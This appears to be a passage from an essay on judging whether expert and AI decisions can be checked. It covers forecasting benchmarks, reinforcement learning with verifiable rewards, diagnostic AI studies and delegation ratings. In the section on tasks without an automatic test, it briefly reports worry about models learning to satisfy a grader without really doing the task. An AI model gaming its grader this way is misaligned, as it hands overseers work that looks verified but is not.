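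This is encouraging for anyone who has to choose a judge without a track record, but less so than the corrected figures suggest. An employer can only use the real, unreliable tests, so the uncorrected figures are the relevant ones. The measures were also only weakly correlated with one another (0.20 on average), so an employer couldn't safely use one in place of the rest.

It is also unclear what the study measured. The ordinary forecasters had worked alone and had no training in probability, which may explain part of their disadvantage on probability problems. A narrow range for the meaning of "likely" may reflect overconfidence as much as consistency. Superforecasters did no better than anyone else on the more direct test of consistency, which was whether people gave a phrase the same meaning when the event changed. The study compared only groups that differed greatly in forecasting skill,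 so it doesn't show that coherence could distinguish between two experienced specialists, who may both know the rules of probability and disagree about the facts.

### Scoring judges against one another

When experts can't be compared with the truth, asking them to rate their colleagues doesn't seem to work as a substitute. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six expert panels in which people's ratings of one another matched years of experience and publications, but not performance on the questions. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them also produced poorly calibrated estimates. Field expertise may not help much even when researchers measure it directly. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) compared forecasts of the results of 100 social science projects and found that experts in the relevant field were no more accurate than other forecasters,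 and that more confident people were less accurate.

Comparing people's judgments with each other works better. In proxy scoring, researchers treat the average of everyone's forecasts as the outcome and score each person by how close they came, which they can do the day the forecasts are made. The average is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts, so someone who is often close to it is probably often close to the truth. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, found that small groups chosen this way, and even single forecasters, could later come close to the accuracy of much larger crowds. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023), in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, also propose a scoring method for finding good forecasters sooner.

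Another version asks people to predict what others will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who rewarded some people for their accuracy and others for matching the predictions of superforecasters. Both groups spent the same amount of time on the questions and consulted the same number of sources. But the second group may have assumed that superforecasters were nearly always right, and so still tried to find the truth. Skilled forecasters who were scored only on matching one another might instead agree on an answer in advance.

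Predicting other people well is also a different ability from being right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses a tournament on threats to humanity, whose organisers used skill at predicting other people's answers as a substitute for accuracy on questions about 2100. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This may mean that people who understand both sides of the argument worry less. It could also be because people tend to assume that others agree with them, so those who hold a common view will predict other people's answers well whether or not the view is correct.

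*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the same tournament that had known answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. On the AI questions, a forecaster who correctly expected faster progress would have lost points for disagreeing with her peers.

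## Whether the conditions carry over to AI

Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but the logic behind their two conditions applies to any learner. Neither a brain nor a computer can learn to predict an outcome without informative cues and some record of how earlier cases turned out. A shortage of informative cues seems to have limited machine learning in the Fragile Families Challenge.

It is less clear whether AI needs the conditions in the same form. People may need quick feedback and years of practice because they forget and see only one case at a time.

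### Kahneman's conditions and reinforcement learning

The closest parallel is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a reward that its designers have defined. In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap, a Google DeepMind researcher, listed what such systems need at a seminar at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Lillicrap had helped to develop AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. AI Futures' *Sage Against the Machine* matches his list with the conditions Kahneman gave for trusting experts' intuition:

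| Kahneman's condition for people | Lillicrap's condition for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| A world regular enough to be predictable | Well-specified episodes, such as a game that ends with a winner |
| Chances to learn the rules from feedback | Freedom to try different actions |
| Rapid and unequivocal feedback | A well-defined reward |
| Many such chances | Lots of relevant data, such as millions of recorded games |

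The last two rows fit well, but the first doesn't, because an episode can be well specified and still unpredictable, like a spin of a roulette wheel. In the second row, Lillicrap asks for more than Kahneman does, since a hiring manager can get feedback without ever trying the applicants she would normally reject.

The table also omits Hogarth's requirement that the cases a learner practises on match the cases it will face. AI Futures raises this problem separately. Nobody would let an algorithm learn by trial and error in real emergencies, so it has to practise in simulated ones, and the skill rarely transfers easily to real ones.

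The essay's main example is a young farmer who sees a cow walking slowly with drooping ears and can't tell whether it is ill or just hungry. An algorithm could learn to help her, but cameras and sensors may miss cues that an experienced farmer would smell or feel. A healthy cow eats plenty, walks steadily and gives milk, and the algorithm's designers would also have to decide how much each of these counts in the reward.

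### Training on verifiable rewards

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, often with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic test of correctness. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people in the industry about how this works. In outline:

1. The developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug, and the tools to do it.
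2. The model attempts the task many times.
3. An automatic grader scores each attempt, for example by running tests that the repaired program has to pass.
4. The training algorithm compares the attempts and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the successful approaches more likely.
5. The developer repeats this with many other tasks and replaces those the model has mastered with harder ones.

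In a simple version of step 4, the algorithm compares each score with the average for that task. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below it. If all 64 pass or all fail, the scores have no differences to learn from. Several interviewees therefore wanted the model to pass each task at least 2 or 3% of the time. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success.

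Developers can buy this kind of feedback. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 to create, and one company estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training. Kahneman and Klein mostly discussed feedback as a feature of a profession, but an AI company can create it wherever someone can write a good test.

### Tasks without an automatic test

The method began with mathematics and programming, where tests are easy to write. Developers have since extended it to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Some of these tasks have a correct answer that a program can compare with the model's. For others, a second language model grades the work against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain.

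In *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems that carry out digital work and describe how programs, people and other models check that work. For example, one benchmark tests software repairs by running the repaired program, while another has a model go through a checklist for each slide presentation.

A checklist replaces a vague question, such as whether a presentation is good, with several easier ones. But a presentation can include every required figure and still persuade nobody. If the checklist's author is wrong about what works, training will teach the model the same mistake, just as junior underwriters learn to agree with senior ones. Even among programs that pass the same software tests, one may be much better designed than the others. The people Barber and Denain interviewed were especially worried about models that learn to satisfy the grader without doing the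 task properly.

Xu and colleagues also distinguish work that is finished on delivery from work that stays open because other people must approve it or later events may require changes. A grader can check a business plan for arithmetic errors as soon as the model finishes it, but can't check whether the business will survive. The methods of 2026 therefore extend quick feedback to whatever someone can inspect on delivery, which in many jobs is only part of what matters.

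### Practice, consistency and other people's experience

AI systems can get far more practice than people when a simulation is accurate. AlphaZero started with random moves and learned by playing against itself until it beat a world champion program in each of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. This worked because the simulated game has the same rules as the real one. Simulations of office work are less reliable. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the imitation websites developers build for practice are too buggy to be useful. A model trained on them would face one of Hogarth's mismatches between the setting where it learns and the setting where it is used.

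Like Goldberg's formulas, AI can also use weak cues more consistently than people do, but language models only partly have this advantage. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, points out that a small change in wording can turn a model's correct answer into a confident mistake. An examiner should therefore test a language model's consistency in the same way as a doctor's, by giving it the same case twice in different words.

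The greatest difference may be how much AI can learn from others' experience. A language model has never treated a patient, but it has learned from the writings of many people who have. A delay of years between a diagnosis and its outcome also doesn't affect training, as long as someone has recorded both. The laboratory experiments in which a delay of a few seconds prevented learning are a poor guide to AI because their results depend on human memory.

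But a model can't learn cues that nobody has written down, such as some that the neonatal nurses used before researchers interviewed them.

### Checking the answer instead of the judge

We can sometimes check an AI system's work without a track record or an outcome. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules.

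In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers. Checking the proof this way didn't require knowing how often Claude's proofs are right. A model that finds a correct proof only once in 100 attempts could still be very useful, because 500 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one, and the checker would identify it.

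However, a proof establishes only the exact statement that someone chose to prove. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. One result is that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or show whether the library does what its users want. Someone still has to judge whether the proven statement is the one that matters, because a proof checker can't.

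Most important decisions, such as whether a company should hire a particular candidate, can't be proved correct from axioms.

### AI forecasters and superforecasters

Forecasting is a good test of whether AI can match human judgment where nobody can check the answer in advance. The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) originally released 1,000 questions about the future every two weeks, so no model could have read the answers during training. Some questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Others, such as whether the number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%, came from databases.

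Superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 questions in the first round, in July 2024. The superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language model, and the best models did about as well as the public.

Later models answered different questions, so the researchers adjusted the scores for difficulty. For market questions, they subtracted the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If a forecaster says 80%, the market says 70% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09, or −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

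Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led AI models by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. If the trend continued, the models would catch up in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models had likely caught up already.

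The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for relevant news and combines forecasts from several models. The comparison with superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning a difference at least as large would arise by chance 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. That is no evidence of a difference, though a small sample can miss a real one. The institute considers parity more likely than an AI lead, and warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts get older.

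### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, thinks the contest was unfair. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who mostly worked alone and hardly updated them. The Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals, and its superforecasters updated often. But ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, so the human score still benefits from combining many people's judgments.

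Good Judgment also complains about the questions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many forecasters thought AI had an advantage on questions about weather, sport and finance, where processing a lot of data helps. Even some market questions are like this, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This is a good reason not to generalise from the benchmark to wars and coups, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the result, because people also pay for forecasts of the weather and the economy.

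A third objection is that some AI systems may just be copying the market prices they see. *The copier line* reports some support for this from the institute's own test models. On an index where always saying 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 on market questions when they weren't shown the price and 68.1 when they were. Repeating the price would have scored about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given.

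Cassi's system and the superforecasters did slightly better than the market price, with adjusted scores of −0.022 and −0.017. But the superforecasters had seen the market prices too, and only 57 of their market questions had been resolved. These scores mainly measure how much a forecaster can improve on the market price, and the best AI system and the best people seem to improve on it by similar small amounts.

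Good Judgment argues that superforecasters can improve on the market where AI can't, citing Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. In a Financial Times test, an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' Brier score for that one decision was better than the market's by less than 0.01. We would need many such decisions to know whether their extra confidence was justified.

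### The latest results

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best AI systems scored against a team of professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

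| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.1, so only the best systems nearly matched the professionals.

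Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he changed his mind after AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that was still under way. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support his new view.

AI and human forecasters may have reached similar accuracy because the questions limit how well anyone can do, or because both rely on the same news and market prices. Later rounds may help separate these explanations, because a clear AI lead would show that the questions were more predictable than the best people's scores suggested.

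All of this evidence is about short-range forecasts. ForecastBench's database questions cover periods from seven days to ten years ahead, but the first three-year forecasts won't come due until July 2027 and the first ten-year forecasts until 2034. Cassi's entry dates from 10 May 2026, so only its 7-day and 30-day forecasts on these questions had come due when the institute announced parity in July. No system first entered in 2026 can have a one-year result on these questions yet.

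Researchers can't fairly test today's models on Tetlock's 25-year forecasts from 1997, because the models' training data already includes which countries built nuclear weapons.

### Simulated patients and real ones

In medicine, correct answers exist, but the test cases may not resemble ordinary patients. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. An early version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test set of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, the system or a physician had to choose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

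Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts working through a case together. The system decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

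| Cases | AI system | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The gap is too large to be luck, and the system had to gather the evidence itself. But the physicians worked alone, whereas in a hospital they could have asked a specialist about a baffling case.

The journal cases are also an unusual sample. Doctors write up a case because it was puzzling and was eventually solved, so a system that readily suspects rare diseases will do well on these cases. Among ordinary patients, the same tendency could cause many false alarms. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has a certain rare disease, and a system detects 83% of these patients but wrongly suspects the disease in 2% of everyone else. Only about 4% of the patients it flags will have the disease. The emergency cases are a better guide to everyday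 medicine, and the system's lead on them was smaller but still large.

In both sets, the system worked from information someone had already written down. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and a doctor may notice how ill someone looks without recording it. The study therefore tested diagnosis after people had done much of the observing.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Science* that tested an OpenAI model on actual cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to hospital, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. This makes it unlikely that AI does well only on specially chosen puzzles, but the hospital had already treated these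 patients, so the test couldn't show whether the model's advice would have improved their care.

In a study Microsoft plans at the same hospital, patients would talk to its system and researchers would compare the system's assessments with physicians' assessments. That would test whether the system can get the information it needs from a real person. To find out whether its advice helps more patients recover, researchers would have to let the advice influence treatment and compare the results with ordinary care.

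### New versions and identical copies

Suppose a hospital tests a model thoroughly, and a few months later the developer replaces it with a new version. The old results are some evidence about the new version, much as a doctor's record is some evidence about a colleague from the same medical school. But the new version may be worse at some tasks even if it is better on average, so the hospital can't assume the old results still apply.

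For tasks with quick results, the hospital can build a new track record fairly soon. ForecastBench gives a new system a preliminary rank after about ten days and adds it to the main leaderboard after 50 days. A model can also answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, so the hospital doesn't have the long wait it would have for a human expert to make enough decisions. But it still has to wait for the outcomes. If these take five years and the developer releases a new version every year, every complete track record will be for a model four or five versions old.

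The hospital could test the new version on stored cases instead, provided the answers weren't in its training data. This is hard to guarantee for public events. Karger and colleagues point out that developers' stated training cut-off dates may be inaccurate, and that later training can add more recent information.

Having many copies of the same model makes some of this easier. Copies with the same instructions and tools have the same abilities, so a thousand hospitals could pool their results and quickly find even a rare fault. Until they find it, though, the fault can harm patients at every hospital that uses the model, whereas a weak doctor harms patients at only one.

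Copies are also a poor source of second opinions. If n judges are equally accurate and their errors correlate at ρ, the average of their answers is about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgments. With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.5, this is about two.

Using models from several developers should help, but the models may still depend on the same information. In *The copier line*, 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices. If the market is badly wrong about an event, most of those forecasts will be wrong too, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

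### Users need feedback too

People who rely on an AI system also need feedback to learn which tasks it does well. Averages can be misleading, as Gans illustrates with a bridge that alternates between safe two-metre spans and dangerous eight-metre ones. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans. Similarly, a model's users may spend most of their time on tasks it handles badly, even if it passes most items on a benchmark.

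In the model Gans builds from this idea, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the ones in between. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance s from one end is

error = s(X − s) / X

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle. Suppose the gap is 8, the error in the middle is 2, and a lawyer can tolerate an error of 1. After some bad experiences, she uses the system only for tasks within about 1.2 of either end.

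The developer then releases a version that also has the answer in the middle of the gap. This splits the gap into two gaps of 4, where the error never exceeds 1, so the lawyer could now use the system for everything. But she still avoids the middle, so she never sees the improvement there. At the edge of her usual range, the error has fallen from 1 to 0.83, which she may not notice. Gans calls this the abstention trap. It is the hot stove effect again, except that the option she avoids has actually improved.

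Gans proves that the trap can last forever if users get feedback only on the tasks they delegate and learn from each task only about similar ones. He doesn't measure how often this happens, and real users have other sources of information. The lawyer might read about the new version or hear from a colleague who uses it more boldly.

He also assumes that a new version is never worse at anything. If that is wrong, users can make the opposite mistake and keep trusting the system on a task it no longer does well. They would discover this only by continuing to check its work.

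One solution is for users to test each new version on some tasks just outside the range where they trust it, since success there is also evidence about tasks slightly further out. When mistakes would be serious, the lawyer can use old cases whose answers she already knows. She should also include a few tasks she delegates every day, in case the new version has got worse at them.

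## Turning the conditions into a rating of decisions

A lawyer can learn from experience which tasks to leave to an AI system, but a bank or hospital that delegates hundreds of kinds of task needs some idea in advance of where mistakes will be noticed. Regularity, feedback and the match between past and future cases all affect this, so it is natural to try to combine them into a rating of how easily a decision can be checked.

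### What the rating would have to do

The rating should apply to a task rather than a profession, because a profession usually includes some work that is easy to check and some that isn't. Two people who rate the same task separately should give it similar scores. Rating a task also has to take much less time than doing it. Nobody will spend an hour rating a ten-minute task, although a manager could rate a type of task once and reuse the score each time it comes up.

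Most importantly, the rating has to predict where people catch errors. This is hard to test from a company's records, because they include only the errors that reviewers caught. Suppose an AI system makes 5 errors in every 100 invoices and 20 in every 100 market analyses. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the invoices and 10% of those in the analyses, the company will record 4.5 errors per 100 invoices and only 2 per 100 analyses, so the analyses will look more reliable because their errors are harder to catch. A fair test would plant known errors in many kinds of task, give reviewers their usual time, and check whether they find a larger share of the errors in tasks with high ratings.

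### The RL Feasibility Index

The closest existing instrument is the RL Feasibility Index, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, built to estimate which jobs AI could learn through reinforcement learning (RL). They took 17,951 tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had a language model rate each one. The model also saw the occupation, since "prepare reports" means formatting tables for a statistical assistant and something much less routine for a chief sustainability officer. The rating works like this:

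1. The model decides whether the task requires a physical body. If it does, the task scores zero and the rating stops there. About 44% of tasks fail at this gate.
2. For the remaining tasks, the model describes the main output and what would make it hard to verify.
3. The model scores the task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a short justification before each score.

| Dimension | A task scores high if | Average score |
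|---|---|---|
| Verification | a program can decide whether the result is correct | 5.2 |
| Simulability | software can imitate the setting cheaply and faithfully | 5.6 |
| Observability | the relevant information exists in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | every instance is much the same | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | it takes few decisions in a row | 5.4 |
| Feedback | signals come often and show which step went wrong | 5.9 |
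| Tool access | a program can do it without clicking through screens | 6.6 |
| Output | it produces something that others can inspect and grade | 6.6 |

The index is the average of the eight scores, S, stretched to run from 0 to 100:

index = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

A task with an average of 5.5 therefore gets 50. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with more weight on the important tasks. Data entry keyers had the highest score of the 894 occupations, 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Forty-seven occupations scored zero.

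### Trainable but not checkable

Dishwashers are among the occupations that score zero, although anyone can see whether a plate is clean, because the index covers only what AI can learn inside software. A low score is therefore not evidence that work is hard to check.

A high score can be just as misleading. Suppose a task gets 2 for verification, because experts disagree about what a good result looks like, and 8 for everything else. Its index is 69, close to those of the ten highest-scoring occupations. The high scores for fast software and tidy digital records offset the low score for verification, even though hardly anyone can tell good work from bad.

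Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that is easy to verify but impossible to simulate is no better for training than one with the opposite problem. This is a good argument against averaging, because if either problem is enough to prevent training, a task with either should score near zero. Under their formula, a task with 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would get 87.5. They also describe simulability as a prerequisite and several other dimensions as obstacles that training can overcome, yet the formula gives every dimension an eighth of the weight.

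For most tasks, the choice of formula makes little difference because the scores tend to rise and fall together. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in them. The choice matters for tasks with one score far below the rest, which are the tasks a careless manager is most likely to delegate by mistake.

The scores for counsellors show how easy the index is to misread. Mental health counsellors, family therapists and substance abuse counsellors score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, even though Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give psychotherapy as an example of work whose results professionals dispute. But the median is only about 29, because so many occupations include physical tasks that score zero, so counsellors score in the mid-30s, well below the average of 52 for tasks that pass the gate. Part of their score probably comes from keeping records and writing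 reports, which are much easier to grade than a conversation with a patient.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave it to future work to compare the index with observed automation, so nobody yet knows how well it predicts which tasks companies will hand to AI. Even perfect predictions wouldn't show that the index measures whether work can be checked, because companies may automate work that they can't check.

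*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds an economic model around that possibility. It gives each task one cost for automating it and another for verifying the result:

cost of verifying = expert's wage × delay / expert's experience

The delay is the time until the outcome is known, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment in a new company. Using an expert with twice the experience halves the cost of verification, unless she also charges twice as much. In the model, companies have reason to use AI wherever it is cheaper than a worker, including on tasks that cost too much to verify.

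The formula counts delay as a cost because the person who approves the work remains responsible until the outcome is known. But a bank that waits two years to learn whether a customer repaid a loan spends almost nothing to find out. A rating of checkability should therefore score delay and cost separately.

### Agreement between AI raters

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used Gemini 3.8 Flash for their main results and repeated the exercise with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.87 to 0.90 for individual tasks and were about 0.97 for whole occupations.

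The physical gate inflates the agreement figures for tasks. Suppose two models agreed about the gate on 95% of tasks, as Gemini and GPT did, but gave unrelated scores to the tasks that passed. Their scores would still correlate at about 0.74, because both would give zero to so many tasks. The overall correlation is therefore a poor measure of how well the models agree on tasks that pass the gate, where the eight dimensions affect the score.

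Models can also rank tasks similarly but score them at different levels. Among tasks that passed the gate, GLM's scores averaged 60 and the other two models' averaged 52. If a company delegated every task that scored above 55, its choice of model would affect how much work it handed over.

Models have agreed less in other attempts. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same instructions for judging whether AI could speed up a task. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used newer models and more detailed instructions, and either difference could explain why their models agreed more.

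AI models can also agree with each other much more closely than people do. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) examined a related question, how much of each O*NET task consists of producing something and how much consists of judging it. Two AI models independently scored 500 tasks, and their scores correlated at 0.99. Four people scored 200 tasks, and their scores correlated with one another at only 0.52 on average, with a typical pair differing by 24 points on a 100-point scale.

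The AI scores were still useful. Scores from Gan's main model correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four people's scores, and they predicted the average of any three people better than the fourth person's scores did. A company that wants to know what a group of people would say about a task may do better to ask a model than one employee. But Gan points out that there is no outside standard for who is right. Models with similar training may simply interpret the instructions in the same way.

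*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) argues that researchers should base such scores on evidence instead of a model's prior impressions. For checkability, the evidence would be the share of planted errors that reviewers find.

### Choosing clinical tasks by regularity and feedback

A proposal from medicine stays closer to Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, suggest deciding how far to automate each clinical task by its "automation readiness level". They recommend automation for tasks with a clear best answer in a regular setting that is unlikely to change unexpectedly. For other tasks, AI could offer a recommendation that a doctor accepts or rejects, or just help the doctor think, for example by listing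 the pros and cons of several treatments.

Their main example is sepsis in children, when the body's response to an infection injures the body itself. The neonatal nurses who spotted infections before blood tests detected them were relying on real regularities. But other judgments about the same disease are much harder to learn or check. Some infections never show up in a laboratory culture, so a negative result doesn't prove that a baby was healthy. Doctors often give antibiotics on suspicion, and by some estimates more than 98% of the newborns who receive them don't need them or get them for too long. If a treated baby recovers, the doctor may not know whether the drug helped.

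Sokol and colleagues don't turn their proposal into a scale, and they note that medicine lacks agreed procedures for developing and introducing such tools. Their example suggests that even "detecting sepsis" may be too broad for one score, because a prediction of tomorrow's culture result is easier to check than a decision about whether a baby needs antibiotics.

### Verifiability in delegation frameworks

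Several frameworks from 2026 treat verifiability as one factor in whether to delegate a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), has the most detailed list. It describes eleven characteristics of a task, including how hard and costly its result is to verify, how bad a failure would be, and whether anyone could undo it.

A proposed rule called contract-first decomposition allows an AI system or a person to delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. Otherwise, the system or person splits the task into smaller parts until each has a suitable check, such as a software test or a formal proof.

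Splitting a decision into parts that can be checked separately suits programming well but has limits elsewhere. A company hiring an executive can check her degree, her employment history and her previous firm's accounts. Even if all of these are correct, she may be the wrong person for the job. Splitting the decision makes the facts easier to check, but the final judgment is still as hard to make.

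Tomašev and colleagues also allow for a "complexity floor". The delegator can skip the whole procedure for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, because arranging and verifying the delegation could take more effort than the task is worth.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) comes closer to a finished rating. A team scores each task on how well defined it is, how easy the result is to verify, how much harm an error would do, and how well AI has already performed on that type of task. A table then sets how much freedom the AI system gets, from tier 1, where it only assists a person, to tier 4, where it works independently within limits.

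If verifiability is low, the task can't rise above tier 1, however well the AI system has performed. If an error would also do serious harm, the team keeps AI out of the task altogether. This is a minimum rule, meaning the weakest score sets the limit.

The framework makes it easier to reduce an AI system's freedom than to increase it. Bara recommends three good work cycles before a task moves from tier 1 to tier 2, five before tier 3 and eight before tier 4. A single critical error moves the task back down immediately. These numbers are reasoned guesses. Bara illustrates the framework with an invented software team and leaves field tests to later research.

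A rating like this describes what a team could check, but people may not check it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a model in which a small change in the ability of a worker or an AI system can make the worker switch from checking the system's output to accepting it unchecked. An improvement in AI could therefore lead people to catch fewer errors, even if the task remains just as checkable.

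### An illustrative rating of five decisions

To see how the choice of formula affects the result, we can rate five decisions by hand. The scores below are illustrations, not measurements, and a reasonable person could move most of them by a point or two. Each runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score always makes the decision easier to check:

- A software team decides whether to accept an AI system's repair to a program, after running its tests.
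- A bank decides whether to lend someone $5,000 for two years.
- A hospital decides whether to act on an AI system's warning that a newborn is developing sepsis.
- A company chooses a new chief executive.
- A government promises to defend another country for the next 25 years.

The loan appears twice. The first row covers only the customers the bank accepts, and the second covers everyone who applies.

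| Decision | Validity | Speed of feedback | Accuracy of feedback | Match of settings | Comparable cases | Low cost of checking | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8.7 | 7 |
| Loan, accepted customers only | 6 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 7.8 | 5 |
| Loan, all applicants | 6 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Sepsis alert | 6 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 4 |
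| Executive hire | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Foreign policy commitment | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0 |

The patch loses points for accuracy because tests can miss a fault. In Bara's scenario, new code passes every test and looks professional but contradicts the business rule it is supposed to follow, and a human reviewer has to catch the error.

Feedback on the sepsis alert comes fairly quickly, since a culture usually gives a result within a few days. But the result may be wrong, and the alert itself can change the outcome. If doctors respond with antibiotics and the baby stays well, either the treatment saved the baby or there was never an infection.

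Company boards rarely choose a chief executive, and they never see how the other candidates would have done. Profits may also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the person they chose. The defence commitment rates worse on nearly every condition. If no war breaks out in 25 years, the promise may have deterred an attack, or nobody may have been planning one. The commitment's validity score is above zero because some long-range political forecasts have beaten simple baselines.

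### The applicants the bank turned down

A loan decision seems easy to check if we look only at accepted customers, because the bank has thousands of similar cases and clear records of who repaid. The RL Feasibility Index also ranks this kind of work highly, placing credit authorizers, checkers and clerks eighth out of 894 occupations with a score of 70.5. Its simulability dimension comes closest to addressing the missing cases, which are the applicants the bank turned away, but it concerns the setting in which a model practises.

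But like the hiring manager, the bank never sees how the people it rejected would have done, so the match score falls from 8 to 2 once the rating covers all applicants. The average only drops from 7.8 to 6.8, which keeps the loan well ahead of the sepsis alert, but the minimum drops from 5 to 2, which puts the loan behind it.

The minimum gives the better warning here. Another 10,000 loans to the same kind of customer wouldn't reveal anything about the people the bank refuses, so a high score for comparable cases shouldn't offset a low score for match, as it would in an average.

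The minimum also shows the bank what to fix. It could lend to 100 of the refused applicants at random. If 15% of them defaulted and each default cost $3,000, the bank would lose $45,000, less the interest the others paid. It would then have an estimate of the default rate among refused applicants, typically within about 4 percentage points of the truth. That might raise the match score to 7 and lower the cost score from 9 to 6. The average would rise only from 6.8 to 7.2, but the minimum would return to 5.

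### Where the minimum goes wrong

Strengths in other conditions can offset some weaknesses. A two-year wait matters much less to a bank with thousands of loans than to a company that appoints one executive in a decade. Using the minimum score leaves this out, so a slow decision with excellent records gets the same score as an equally slow one with no records.

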